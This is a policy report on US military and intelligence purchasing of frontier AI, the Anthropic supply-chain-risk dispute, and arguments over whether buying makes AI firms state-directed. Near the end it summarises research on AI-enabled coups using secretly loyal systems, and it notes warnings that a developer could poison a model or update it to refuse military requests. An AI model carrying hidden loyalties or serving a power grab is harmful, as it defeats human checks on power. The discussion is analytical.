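# Defense and Intelligence Buying of Frontier AI and the Independence of AI Firms

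## How American defense and intelligence agencies buy frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the companies that make them. The United States military and intelligence agencies buy these models from several rival companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026. They buy through ordinary software licenses, prototype agreements, shared cloud contracts, and contractors that build the models into larger systems. Although the government does not own these companies and no statute makes them its suppliers, it is an unusually large customer, can press for its own contract terms, and decides whose systems may handle classified data. This raises the question of whether buying alone, without nationalization, could turn separately owned firms into one system that the state directs.

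The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the largest buyer. About 3 million people work for it, including civilians and contractors, and several of its offices buy AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signs agreements with AI companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, manages its main cloud contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, acts as chief technology officer and has publicly represented the department in the newest deals.

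Half of the intelligence community's 18 organizations, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so military and intelligence buyers overlap. The other half includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency, also negotiates purchasing agreements that agencies across the government can use.

### Owning, compelling and contracting

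A government that owns a company can direct it by choosing the people who run it. The United States seldom does this. For example, it owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos but hires a contractor to operate it. Owning shares also does not always give the government control. In August 2025, it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board.

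The government can compel a company to fill a particular order while leaving its owners in place. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and to fill it before other customers' orders. President Trump used the act in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

A contract, however, needs the company's consent. The company can reject the offer, ask for different terms, or decline to renew the agreement when it ends. The government's power comes from what it can offer or take away, mainly future orders.

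The extent of that power depends on the market. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and they often use the word for a market with a dominant buyer too, one so large that sellers must largely accept its price and terms. Such a buyer can offer less or ask for more than an ordinary customer could, because sellers have no good alternative. The US Navy is such a buyer for shipyards that build nuclear submarines.

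An AI company looks different because it sells much the same model to banks, programmers and the general public. But the Pentagon's importance as a customer depends on how the market is defined. Chatbots have customers everywhere, while only the US government buys AI for its Secret and Top Secret networks. The Pentagon can therefore be a minor customer of a company overall and the only customer for one line of its work.

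### The purchasing routes

Federal agencies buy AI in several ways, and the route they choose determines whose terms come first. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main direct routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. She argues that suppliers routinely limit the government's use of their products. Whether they can do so in a given case depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

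Agencies most often buy frontier AI through commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal buying. Part 12 covers goods and services that companies already sell on the open market. The vendor's standard terms apply by default, including its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its AI. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money for them.

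Two common variants work similarly. An agency may get AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, as an upgrade to office software it already licenses. The existing license terms then apply, and the agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change them for AI. An agency may also order from the GSA's schedule, a catalog of agreements negotiated in advance. It then inherits the terms the GSA and the vendor agreed on and has little authority to change them.

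A negotiated contract under Part 15 of the same regulation gives the agency the most room to negotiate. The agency starts with its own request for proposals and can bargain over usage, data rights, transparency and oversight. But as Tillipman notes, agencies tend to avoid Part 15 for fast-moving AI purchases because it is slow and heavy on procedure, and the Pentagon's leaders have pushed for quick commercial buying instead.

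Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses for research, prototypes and some production, are not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Neither side's standard terms apply by default, so an agency can negotiate for broad rights and a company for restrictions. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it may give the same company a production deal without a new competition, so a small early agreement can lead to a much larger one.

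The remaining route is to buy through an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' models into a system and sells the whole system to the government. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the best-known example. Its Maven Smart System includes other companies' AI models and gives military staff a common tool for intelligence and planning. Anthropic's Claude models entered classified work this way, through a partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

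A sale through an integrator involves two contracts: the integrator's agreement with the government and its license from the AI company. By default, the integrator settles the terms with the agency, within the limits of that license. The AI company may have no direct contract with the agency that uses its model, and its usage policy applies to the agency only to the extent that the integrator passes it on.

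All of these are defaults, and a buyer with enough leverage can negotiate out of any of them. Even when a vendor's standard terms apply by default, the vendor may give them up to keep the sale.

### Shared cloud contracts

Frontier models run in large data centers, so an agency that wants one on its own networks needs somewhere to host it. The Pentagon buys hosting, storage and other computing services through a shared cloud contract. The department first approves a few vendors and sets a ceiling on total spending over the contract's life. Approval gives a vendor the right to compete for orders but very little money. Later, when an office needs computing, it issues a task order, the approved vendors compete for it, and the winner earns the revenue from that order.

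The Pentagon first tried to buy cloud computing from a single company. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon, the losing finalist, sued, and the work stalled. In July 2021 the department cancelled JEDI and said it would buy from several vendors instead.

The result was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), for which the Pentagon named four vendors in December 2022 (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). Each vendor holds its own contract, but all four share a $9 billion ceiling, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's contract file. The file provides for three years plus two optional years, which would extend JWCC to December 2027, and allows offices across the department to place their own orders.

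Officials said the department had issued more than 200 task orders by 2026 and took an average of 45 business days to award each one, according to *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, AFCEA's account of a military technology conference. The Department of the Navy (2026) announced a batch of orders on June 16, and *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026) reported that all four vendors received one.

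The sums are less certain. Perez, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, cited orders totaling more than $3.9 billion "as of the last fiscal year", apparently the one that ended in September 2025. A year later, Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reported that only $1 billion had been obligated, or legally committed. The larger figure probably counts the full value of each order over its life, and the smaller one only the money committed so far, but neither article explains the gap.

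By either count, the total is far below the ceiling. The vendors have equal places on the contract, but Amazon had 55 percent of the obligated money, Microsoft 28 percent, and Google and Oracle a combined 17 percent.

DISA plans to replace JWCC with a broader arrangement, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. In an official notice from May 2026, which FedOps reproduces, the agency described three contracts: one for the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), one for software and smaller cloud providers, and one for start-ups and small businesses. By September the agency had changed the plan to three tiers under two contracts, MeriTalk reported.

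The Core contract covers the hyperscalers. It has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years, and bids were due on October 6, 2026. The Premier contract would cover all other vendors. DISA expected to publish Premier's final terms in early 2027 and pick vendors that summer or fall, according to Washington Technology.

Draft documents for the hyperscaler contract called for AI and machine learning tools at every classification level, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. The marketplace would let in many more sellers than JWCC does and put them all behind a single government storefront. DISA officials want military users to choose among services there without having to think about the underlying contracts.

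The intelligence agencies also moved from one vendor to several. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon its Commercial Cloud Services contract (C2S), reportedly worth $600 million over ten years, to build a cloud for the whole intelligence community. In November 2020 it awarded Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), under which Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle compete for task orders for up to 15 years. The CIA did not publish a value for C2E, but press reports at the time put it in the tens of billions of dollars. All four JWCC vendors are also on the CIA's contract.

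### From prototypes to classified networks

Large agreements made directly with AI companies began in the summer of 2025. On July 14, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with limited human help. All four awards were other transaction agreements. According to the announcement, military staff could already use AI models through intermediaries, including Maven and Ask Sage, a company whose software powered an Army workspace for language models.

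The announced sums are ceilings, so they are poor evidence of how much the companies were paid. OpenAI received the first award, in June, and Breaking Defense (2025) found that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million of the possible $200 million at signing. HigherGov, a service that compiles federal contract records, lists the agreement's potential value at $1,999,999, about 1 percent of the announced figure, and shows an extension to June 2027. The other companies' awards may have gone differently.

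On December 9, 2025, the War Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered its whole workforce Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work (War Department, 2025). Officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok soon afterward. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), ChatGPT and Grok were not added until August 31, 2026, and Claude was left out because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use. Google was therefore the platform's only supplier of frontier models for almost nine months.

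Use of generative AI in the department grew quickly. About 80,000 people there used generative AI of any kind at the start of the second Trump administration, a senior official said at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that GenAI.mil had passed one million users within two months of its launch. The platform had 1.3 million users by May 2026 and 1.7 million by September 22.

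The official estimated that about half a million of those people used it almost every day. That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If they count the same people, this weekly figure and the total who have ever logged in cannot both be right, because the total is lower. The total is safer to rely on because it comes with a denominator (3 million personnel) and fits the earlier counts.

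The Pentagon next made agreements to use AI on classified networks. In February 2026, xAI and OpenAI each reached a separate agreement for classified work, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the deals. Her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) asked the Pentagon how those terms compared with later ones. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle will deploy their AI on Secret and more highly classified networks for "lawful operational use".

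Some news reports of that day count seven companies and others eight because the list changed after the first announcement. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the first press release, in the morning, listed seven. A few hours later Michael's office posted on X that Oracle had joined, and the official release now includes it.

The eight companies are a mixed group. OpenAI makes models, and Nvidia makes chips and some models. Reflection is a start-up backed by Nvidia. According to Warren, it had not publicly released a model by July. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are the four companies that sell the Pentagon cloud services through JWCC. Google therefore has a cloud contract, a prototype agreement for its models and a place on the classified networks.

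The announcement of the May agreements included no prices and no dates for when the models would become available. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. Michael justified the deals by saying that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having eight suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without any one of them.

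### Four tests of a state-directed system

Many companies can sell to the same government and remain independent of it, as office furniture makers do. Separately owned firms become a state-directed system only if they meet all four of the following tests. The examples are hypothetical.

- The firms work under the same government terms. This would be so if every leading AI company had to sign one identical clause on military use and none could obtain an exception.
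- They cannot leave at a bearable cost. A company would be in this position if ending its military work also cost it the cloud hosts and civilian customers that it needs to survive.
- They build or withhold things at the government's direction, beyond what the government orders for itself. An example would be a company that keeps a finished model off the public market because defense officials told it to.
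- Their systems, data or staff work as one under government coordination. Engineers from rival companies might, for instance, train a single model together in a facility that a federal office runs.

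## The argument that government buying binds AI firms into one state-directed system

People who expect government buying to produce a state-directed system think this can happen without anyone planning it. In their view, ordinary contracts bring a large customer and its suppliers closer together until little except legal ownership separates them. American economists made this argument about aircraft and missile makers in the 1960s, and several writers now make versions of it about frontier AI companies.

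### Contractors as part of the state

John Kenneth Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) makes the broadest version of the argument. When the army bought mules or muskets, a lobbyist who won over one official could win the sale. A new combat aircraft requires many decisions. Company engineers and military officers work on it together for years, through layers of committees, and a company that joins late has little chance of getting the contract.

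Galbraith, an economist, called the managers and specialists who really run a large company its "technostructure". He argued that at an Air Force contractor, these people come to see the Air Force's goals as their own through daily work with it, and persuade it to adopt some of theirs. He concluded that the large contractor was in effect an extension of the military service it supplied, and predicted that the line between such companies and the state would disappear.

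Galbraith also thought this closeness made executives cautious, because a company whose staff have meetings in Washington every day cannot have its president attacking the administration. He judged the head of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas no more likely to criticize the Air Force in public than a Soviet industrial manager was to criticize the ministry above him. In a later edition he added that businessmen from smaller companies had lobbied effectively against the Vietnam War, while executives of the largest corporations had almost entirely stayed out of it. That fits his theory, although large companies may have had other reasons to avoid a divisive issue.

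Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had worked at Boeing, reached a similar conclusion from military contracts. In a 1968 article, he proposed that the military and its main suppliers were converging, as the government took over the entrepreneur's job of choosing products and bearing risk and the companies came to resemble government arsenals.

Weidenbaum (1992) wrote in *Reducing Regulation of the Defense Industry* that the Pentagon offered dozens of standard contract clauses on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. These clauses let officials review and veto a supplier's choice of subcontractors, its internal financial system and how much overtime its staff worked. He cited a Pentagon official who had asked a public utility and a defense contractor for the government rules they worked under. The utility produced a few pages, while the contractor had more than 450 specifications, directives and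 instructions, which weighed several hundred pounds.

Weidenbaum saw this as a form of regulation that scholars had overlooked because no regulatory agency carried it out. The government had this authority because it was the only customer to whom a company could legally sell a nuclear submarine or an intercontinental missile.

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering, went further in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), arguing that the Pentagon had stopped being a customer and become the contractors' head office. As defense secretary under President Kennedy, Robert McNamara, who had been president of Ford, set up a central office like those of large manufacturers. By Melman's count, about 15,000 people there arranged work with the companies and another 40,000 checked that the companies complied. The Pentagon owned only a minority of the industrial capital used in military production,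 but Melman did not think this mattered, since the managers of an ordinary corporation also control factories they do not own.

One of Melman's examples is the F-111 warplane. The Pentagon gave the contract to General Dynamics, which was deep in debt, although he considered Boeing's bid much stronger. He saw this as a head office rescuing one of its divisions. But an ordinary buyer might do the same to keep a second aircraft maker in business, so the case is weaker evidence of central management than the contract rules are.

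In *How the Military Economy Works*, Melman (1974) later called this kind of arrangement "state capitalism", meaning a business economy whose top directors are in the government. Private companies can still operate within it.

Galbraith and Melman disagreed about how much the Pentagon controlled its contractors. Galbraith described influence running both ways. A company that helps develop a fighter has a say in the plane's mission, in how many the Air Force needs and, by implication, in which enemy it will face. Melman thought control ran mainly from the Pentagon to the companies. Contractors' staff did move into Pentagon jobs, but he compared them to division managers promoted to headquarters, which does not put the divisions in charge. If Galbraith is right, long-term government buying merges companies with the state without giving the state control, so only Melman's account describes a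 state-directed system.

Linda Weiss, a political scientist, extended the argument to start-ups and venture capital in *America Inc.?* (2014). She studied organizations that are neither clearly public nor clearly private, such as In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit fund set up at the CIA's initiative in 1999 to invest in young technology companies. In her account, security agencies use these hybrids to reach innovative companies that would avoid ordinary defense work, and the companies get money and an early customer. Because each side needs the other, her work is better evidence that the public and private sectors are merging than that companies follow government orders.

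### How the argument changes for AI

The older theories mostly concerned companies that depended on military orders. Galbraith quoted figures showing that Lockheed made 88 percent of its sales to the military between 1961 and 1967. Frontier AI companies sell to a much wider market. Galbraith thought companies with smaller military sales still depended on the state, which trained their workers, paid for risky technology and kept up demand across the economy. But almost every large company depends on the state in those ways, so this dependence gives the Pentagon no particular leverage over any one of them. Writers on AI therefore look for leverage in the government's security powers, its control over who may do classified work and its contract terms.

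Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, coined the phrase "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in government control. Its 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization* called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. The group expected the US government to adopt one policy measure after another as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in 2026, likewise warned that the word "nationalization" can obscure the real question.

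Convergence's forecast supports the idea that government control can grow without ownership. It gives weaker support to the idea that buying produces this control, because it covers many government powers besides contracts. It is also consistent with a government that controls the uses of AI that affect national security but takes little interest in the rest of a company's business.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) makes the bolder claim that every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that changes the balance of power between states has ended up under government authority for security purposes. Grogan cites nuclear power, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography as examples, and expects AI to follow them.

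Cryptography fits Grogan's argument poorly. The US government demanded spare keys to encrypted messages and, as Grogan concedes, lost the practical fight once free encryption software had spread. He counts the case anyway because, he says, the government had first established a right of access in principle. A rule that counts defeats as confirmation is of little use for predicting what will happen to AI companies.

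Grogan's account of the security market is more useful. An ordinary customer chooses among existing sellers, but in classified work the government decides through clearance and vetting which companies may sell at all. A company it refuses cannot make up for that with a lower price or better technology. Grogan also treats competition as a means of control. The government would have no leverage over a sole capable supplier, so it keeps several and can credibly threaten to exclude any of them.

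On this argument, the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May 2026 strengthened its hold on each of them. But a buyer would sign the same contracts whether it wanted control over its suppliers or, as the Pentagon said, a more secure supply. The two motives would lead to different behavior only when a supplier refused a demand.

Part of Grogan's argument counts against integration. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suit the government best because an agency can adapt them to classified work without the developer's help. A government that could meet its needs this way would have much less reason to control the developers.

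Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, published in March 2026, described how the Defense Department's requirements for companies that want contracts can become de facto rules beyond the Pentagon. The General Services Administration had already drafted guidance that would add "all lawful uses" language to its own procurement guidelines. Axios called this "regulation-by-contract" and expected it to continue while Congress debated AI laws.

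This is close to Weidenbaum's argument, except that the excessive rules his contractors faced were written down. Axios warned that governing AI one contract at a time could leave companies unsure what the government expects. A company in that position has a reason to avoid even things the government would accept.

### The argument in five steps

None of these authors makes the whole argument about AI. Their work can be combined into an argument with five steps, some better supported than others.

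1. The government becomes a customer that AI companies do not want to lose. Galbraith, Weidenbaum and Melman all describe this among weapons makers. For AI companies it is an assumption, since their other customers could matter far more to them. The dependence may also be mutual: Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Axios that the government needs the AI companies.

2. Security accreditation, the set of approvals needed to handle sensitive or classified data, raises the cost of leaving. Grogan supports only part of this. He shows that clearance keeps companies out, and that cloud providers spent years and a great deal of money on their approvals. But the lock-in he describes mostly ties customers to their cloud provider. Whether a provider or a model developer could afford to walk away from the government is a separate question, and the argument assumes that it could not.

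3. Common contract terms remove the differences between companies. If every supplier has to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which permits every use that the law allows, it no longer matters to the Pentagon that one had a stricter usage policy than another. Weidenbaum and Melman give strong support for this step in weapons buying, where the clauses were standard. Axios supports it for AI as a tendency, because the terms were still spreading when it reported.

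4. The government punishes a company that refuses, and the others notice. Grogan's threat of exclusion belongs here. So does Axios's report that at least 100 customers asked to pause or cancel their contracts with Anthropic, by its lawyer's count, after the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The older authors offer less help, since they wrote about contractors that rarely refused anything.

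5. The remaining companies adapt before anyone asks them to. Galbraith is the main authority for this step, but he gives two explanations for it. Some executives keep quiet because too much is at stake. Others have come to share the military's goals and feel no pressure at all. Neither he nor anyone else in this group shows that AI companies behave this way.

The argument does not need every step to be equally strong. A company that earns very little from the Pentagon could still be afraid to refuse it if being punished would drive away customers such as banks and drug makers. For AI companies, then, a strong fourth step could make up for a weak first one. Weapons makers had few civilian customers to lose, so the older theories did not need to cover this possibility.

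Even if all five steps hold, they do not produce a full state-directed system. They would put the companies under the same terms and make it hard to leave. If the companies adapted their products as well as their public statements, they might also build or withhold models to suit the government. But nothing in the five steps joins the companies' systems, data or staff. Galbraith's mixed teams of engineers and officers and Weiss's hybrid bodies come closest, but they connect companies to the government and not necessarily to each other.

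### Why separate ownership matters

Private ownership is one of the ways a free society divides power. An official who controls the police does not usually also control people's jobs, and a company that disagrees with the government can say so and stay in business. Melman based his warning on this division. *The American Corporate-State Regime*, a chapter from late in his career, repeats his argument that liberty depends partly on keeping people's roles as citizens and employees separate. When the same officials hold power over both, he argued, the country has taken on a feature of totalitarian government, whatever the officials intend.

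Melman wrote in The Texas Observer (1991) that the Constitution makes the president chief executive and commander in chief but does not grant the top position in the economy. He thought presidents had gained something close to that position by running a military economy of 35,000 prime contractors and about 100,000 subcontractors.

Reviewers at the time took these warnings seriously. *Government and the Corporations*, a review in The New Republic, largely agreed with Galbraith and concluded that Americans lived in a "new constitutional order" in which economic and political power had fused. The New York Review of Books summarized Melman's subject as a second political economy inside the United States that was "neither capitalist nor democratic".

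One can accept this description without being alarmed by it. Galbraith saw a danger to freedom of thought, but he also expected some good to come from recognizing large contractors as part of the state. People could then press them to serve public goals, and the contractors could no longer hide behind their private status. Weidenbaum objected mainly to the waste and the loss of business initiative. Grogan sides with the government, arguing that a company has no right to withhold a strategic technology from uses the state has found lawful.

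AI adds a danger that these older writers did not have to consider, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought described in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this check. The paper's main concerns are systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models.

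They recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers. This safeguard works only if at least one provider can refuse an improper request and survive. If all of them work under the same terms and fear exclusion, a leader who gets one to comply may be able to count on the rest. An "any lawful use" clause would not authorize a coup, but it could leave the government to judge what is lawful when outside judgment matters most.

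The same paper also warns that the heads of AI companies could use their own systems to seize power. Keeping the companies independent of the government therefore does not remove the danger, and some government oversight would reduce it. The division of power depends on whether each side can still check the other.

### What would count against the argument

The clearest evidence against the argument would be a company that refused the Pentagon's terms, kept its cloud hosts and most of its civilian customers, and could still compete for government work later. It would not be enough for the company to survive in a much weaker state, because other companies would still have reason to avoid the same treatment.

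If companies negotiated substantially different limits on military use and kept them when their contracts came up for renewal, that would undermine the claim that common contract terms erase the differences between companies. The claim that accreditation makes it hard for a company to leave classified work would also be undermined if one gave up that work and lost only the revenue from it.

The fifth step is the hardest to check, because a company that keeps quiet out of fear looks just like one that agrees. Comparing the Pentagon's suppliers with AI companies that have no military business could help. If both groups loosened their rules on military use at the same time, competition or a change in opinion would explain the shift better than government buying. The argument would gain support if only the suppliers loosened theirs, especially soon after another company was punished.

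The evidence also has to concern government buying. Axios quoted Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, listing other ways the Trump administration intervenes in AI, including trade restrictions, immigration controls and ownership stakes in companies. A company that withheld a model because of an export rule would be obeying a regulation, so its case would not be evidence about the government's power as a customer.

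Some versions of the argument leave no room for contrary evidence. Grogan wrote that the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation would not affect his conclusion. If the company won, he argued, the same conflict would return later, and if it lost, the precedent would cover every other supplier. His prediction has no deadline, so a period without conflict would not disprove it. The five steps are easier to test because they concern the terms companies can get now, what they would lose by leaving, and what happens when they refuse.

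## The arguments that the firms stay independent

Writers who doubt that government buying can tie AI companies to the state give three reasons. Some think the companies can afford to lose the government's business. Others think the military needs the companies more than they need the military. Still others think the government is only deciding how to use a product it has bought, without interfering in the company itself.

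These arguments all draw on the same dispute. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack without human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation shuts the supplier out of covered government purchases, even as a subcontractor. Anthropic challenged the finding in court.

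### The market view

On the market view, AI companies stay independent because they have many other customers. If the Pentagon's terms are bad, a company gives up one line of business and keeps the rest.

Procurement law partly supports this view. Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time", and in a commercial purchase, a usage policy that rules out certain military work is an ordinary license term. However, Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an other transaction agreement, so the company had to negotiate its exceptions.

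TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed on Anthropic's side, traces commercial buying to a 1994 law. Congress told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, to reduce research, lead times and design specifications. Federal law also limits the clauses agencies can add to these purchases to those that implement a law or executive order, or fit standard commercial practice. Companies that sell commercially therefore work under much lighter rules than the contractors Weidenbaum described, and his evidence about weapons makers may not apply to them.

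The trade groups also warned that companies might stop working for the government. They argued that if officials could turn a dispute over contract terms into a security finding, technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. A military that wants the newest technology has to take this warning seriously.

People who hold the market view also expect competition to keep the companies independent. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small AI companies in the defense business began getting calls from generals and investors after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

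Civilian customers and employees can also lead a company to seek changes to the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the designation. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Days later, OpenAI announced new contract language against domestic surveillance. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the change to this backlash but argues that the new language still leaves much of the interpretation to the government.

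Supporters of the integration argument can accept most of this and reply that the designation raised the cost of refusing. Besides the revenue from the lost contract, a designated company loses sales to other contractors, which have to keep its product out of their Pentagon work. The trade groups reported terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that needed to reengineer what they sold to the government.

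By the fall, one of those trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was more pessimistic. An appeals court had upheld the designation in September, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) described the result as a "potentially coercive mechanism" for procurement. CCIA highlighted a dissenting judge's warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Commercial terms would still be the default, but a company that enforced them could face exclusion.

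In October, 17 former national security officials urged the court to reconsider its ruling, which they said would threaten all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The former officials and the trade groups opposed the designation, so they had reason to stress how far it reached. But other companies will be more careful about refusing if they believe these warnings.

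### The reverse-dependence view

On the reverse-dependence view, the state is the weaker party because it rents systems that it cannot build, inspect or easily replace. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace this weakness back several decades. During the Second World War, government planners dictated how industry produced weapons, allocated scarce materials, and set prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government was outsourcing more of its technology development and letting its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases decline.

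Officials expected commercial competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. But defense budgets fell after the Cold War, contractors merged into a few dominant companies, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest and possibly the most consequential case of the same policy.

Their main example is the Maven Smart System. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The system holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn those data into targeting recommendations. The Pentagon could not leave Palantir just by replacing the AI models inside Maven.

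Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as its main industry partner. Google withdrew a year later, after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. Supporters of the market view could cite Google's withdrawal as proof that a company can leave. Toh and Mullins think the episode shows that the Pentagon replaced one private supplier with another without asking whether it should outsource the work at all.

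They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, especially the data, and to accept the upfront cost. They do not want it to stop buying commercial technology.

Other evidence suggests the Pentagon has limited capacity to supervise its suppliers. Retirements, buyouts and staff cuts have shrunk the workforce that manages purchases, according to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the department's AI strategy. In 2025, lawmakers were considering a defense bill that would roll back disclosures about suppliers' costs and tests of their technical promises, Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* reported.

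Commercial buying makes it hard for the government to get audit rights, data protections and safeguards against lock-in. Tillipman sees this as a more serious failure than the companies' limits on use. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would require more reporting about large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, put the problem in more general terms. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep authoritative control over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

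- policy: which kinds of output may inform which actions
- routing: which models and reviewers handle a task
- versions: when to upgrade a model, replace it or return to an older one
- constraints: what the system refuses to do and which cases it passes to a higher level
- audit: the logs and records that let people review what happened
- action: final approval, particularly when the military may use force.

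Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is not enough to meet this definition, because an officer who approves every strike may still be choosing from options that the vendor's settings have narrowed.

Wei and Shu identify five ways a vendor can gain this kind of influence, none of which requires it to intend harm. It can build its usage policy into the model, or release an update that makes the model refuse requests it used to accept. It can withdraw the service, and the possibility of withdrawal gives it bargaining power. It may be the only party able to find out why the model refused a request. Over time, military staff may adjust their expectations to what the vendor allows.

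They propose that the state own the software that assigns tasks, applies rules, keeps records and controls approval. Commercial models would be replaceable parts within it. They suggest testing a system by asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

The paper is conceptual and withholds the inner workings of its authors' design. It defines the danger clearly but gives no evidence of how often vendors use such power. Pentagon officials share the concern. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned in March that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military, according to Fortune (2026).

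The integration side's best reply is that the military can depend on the AI industry without depending on any one company in it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude by September. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the two reports they cited on its struggle to remove Claude were from March.

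Dependence can also give the government a reason to take control. Shortly before the designation, Michael said that no company would remove software the department was using until the department had an alternative. Officials were considering using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. If the government cannot do without a supplier but can legally compel it, the government's weak market position may not make the supplier any more independent.

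### The accountability view

Michael argued for government authority in February 2026. He said that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the military complies, and that a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy without having been elected. He called this "not democratic" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He accepted that military AI needs guardrails but wanted them to suit military work.

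He also had practical objections. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, he gave the example of a hypersonic missile that the military has 90 seconds to shoot down. A rule requiring a human decision at every step might make that impossible. He told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. If each unforeseen case required the vendor's consent, the military might have to negotiate with a company during an operation.

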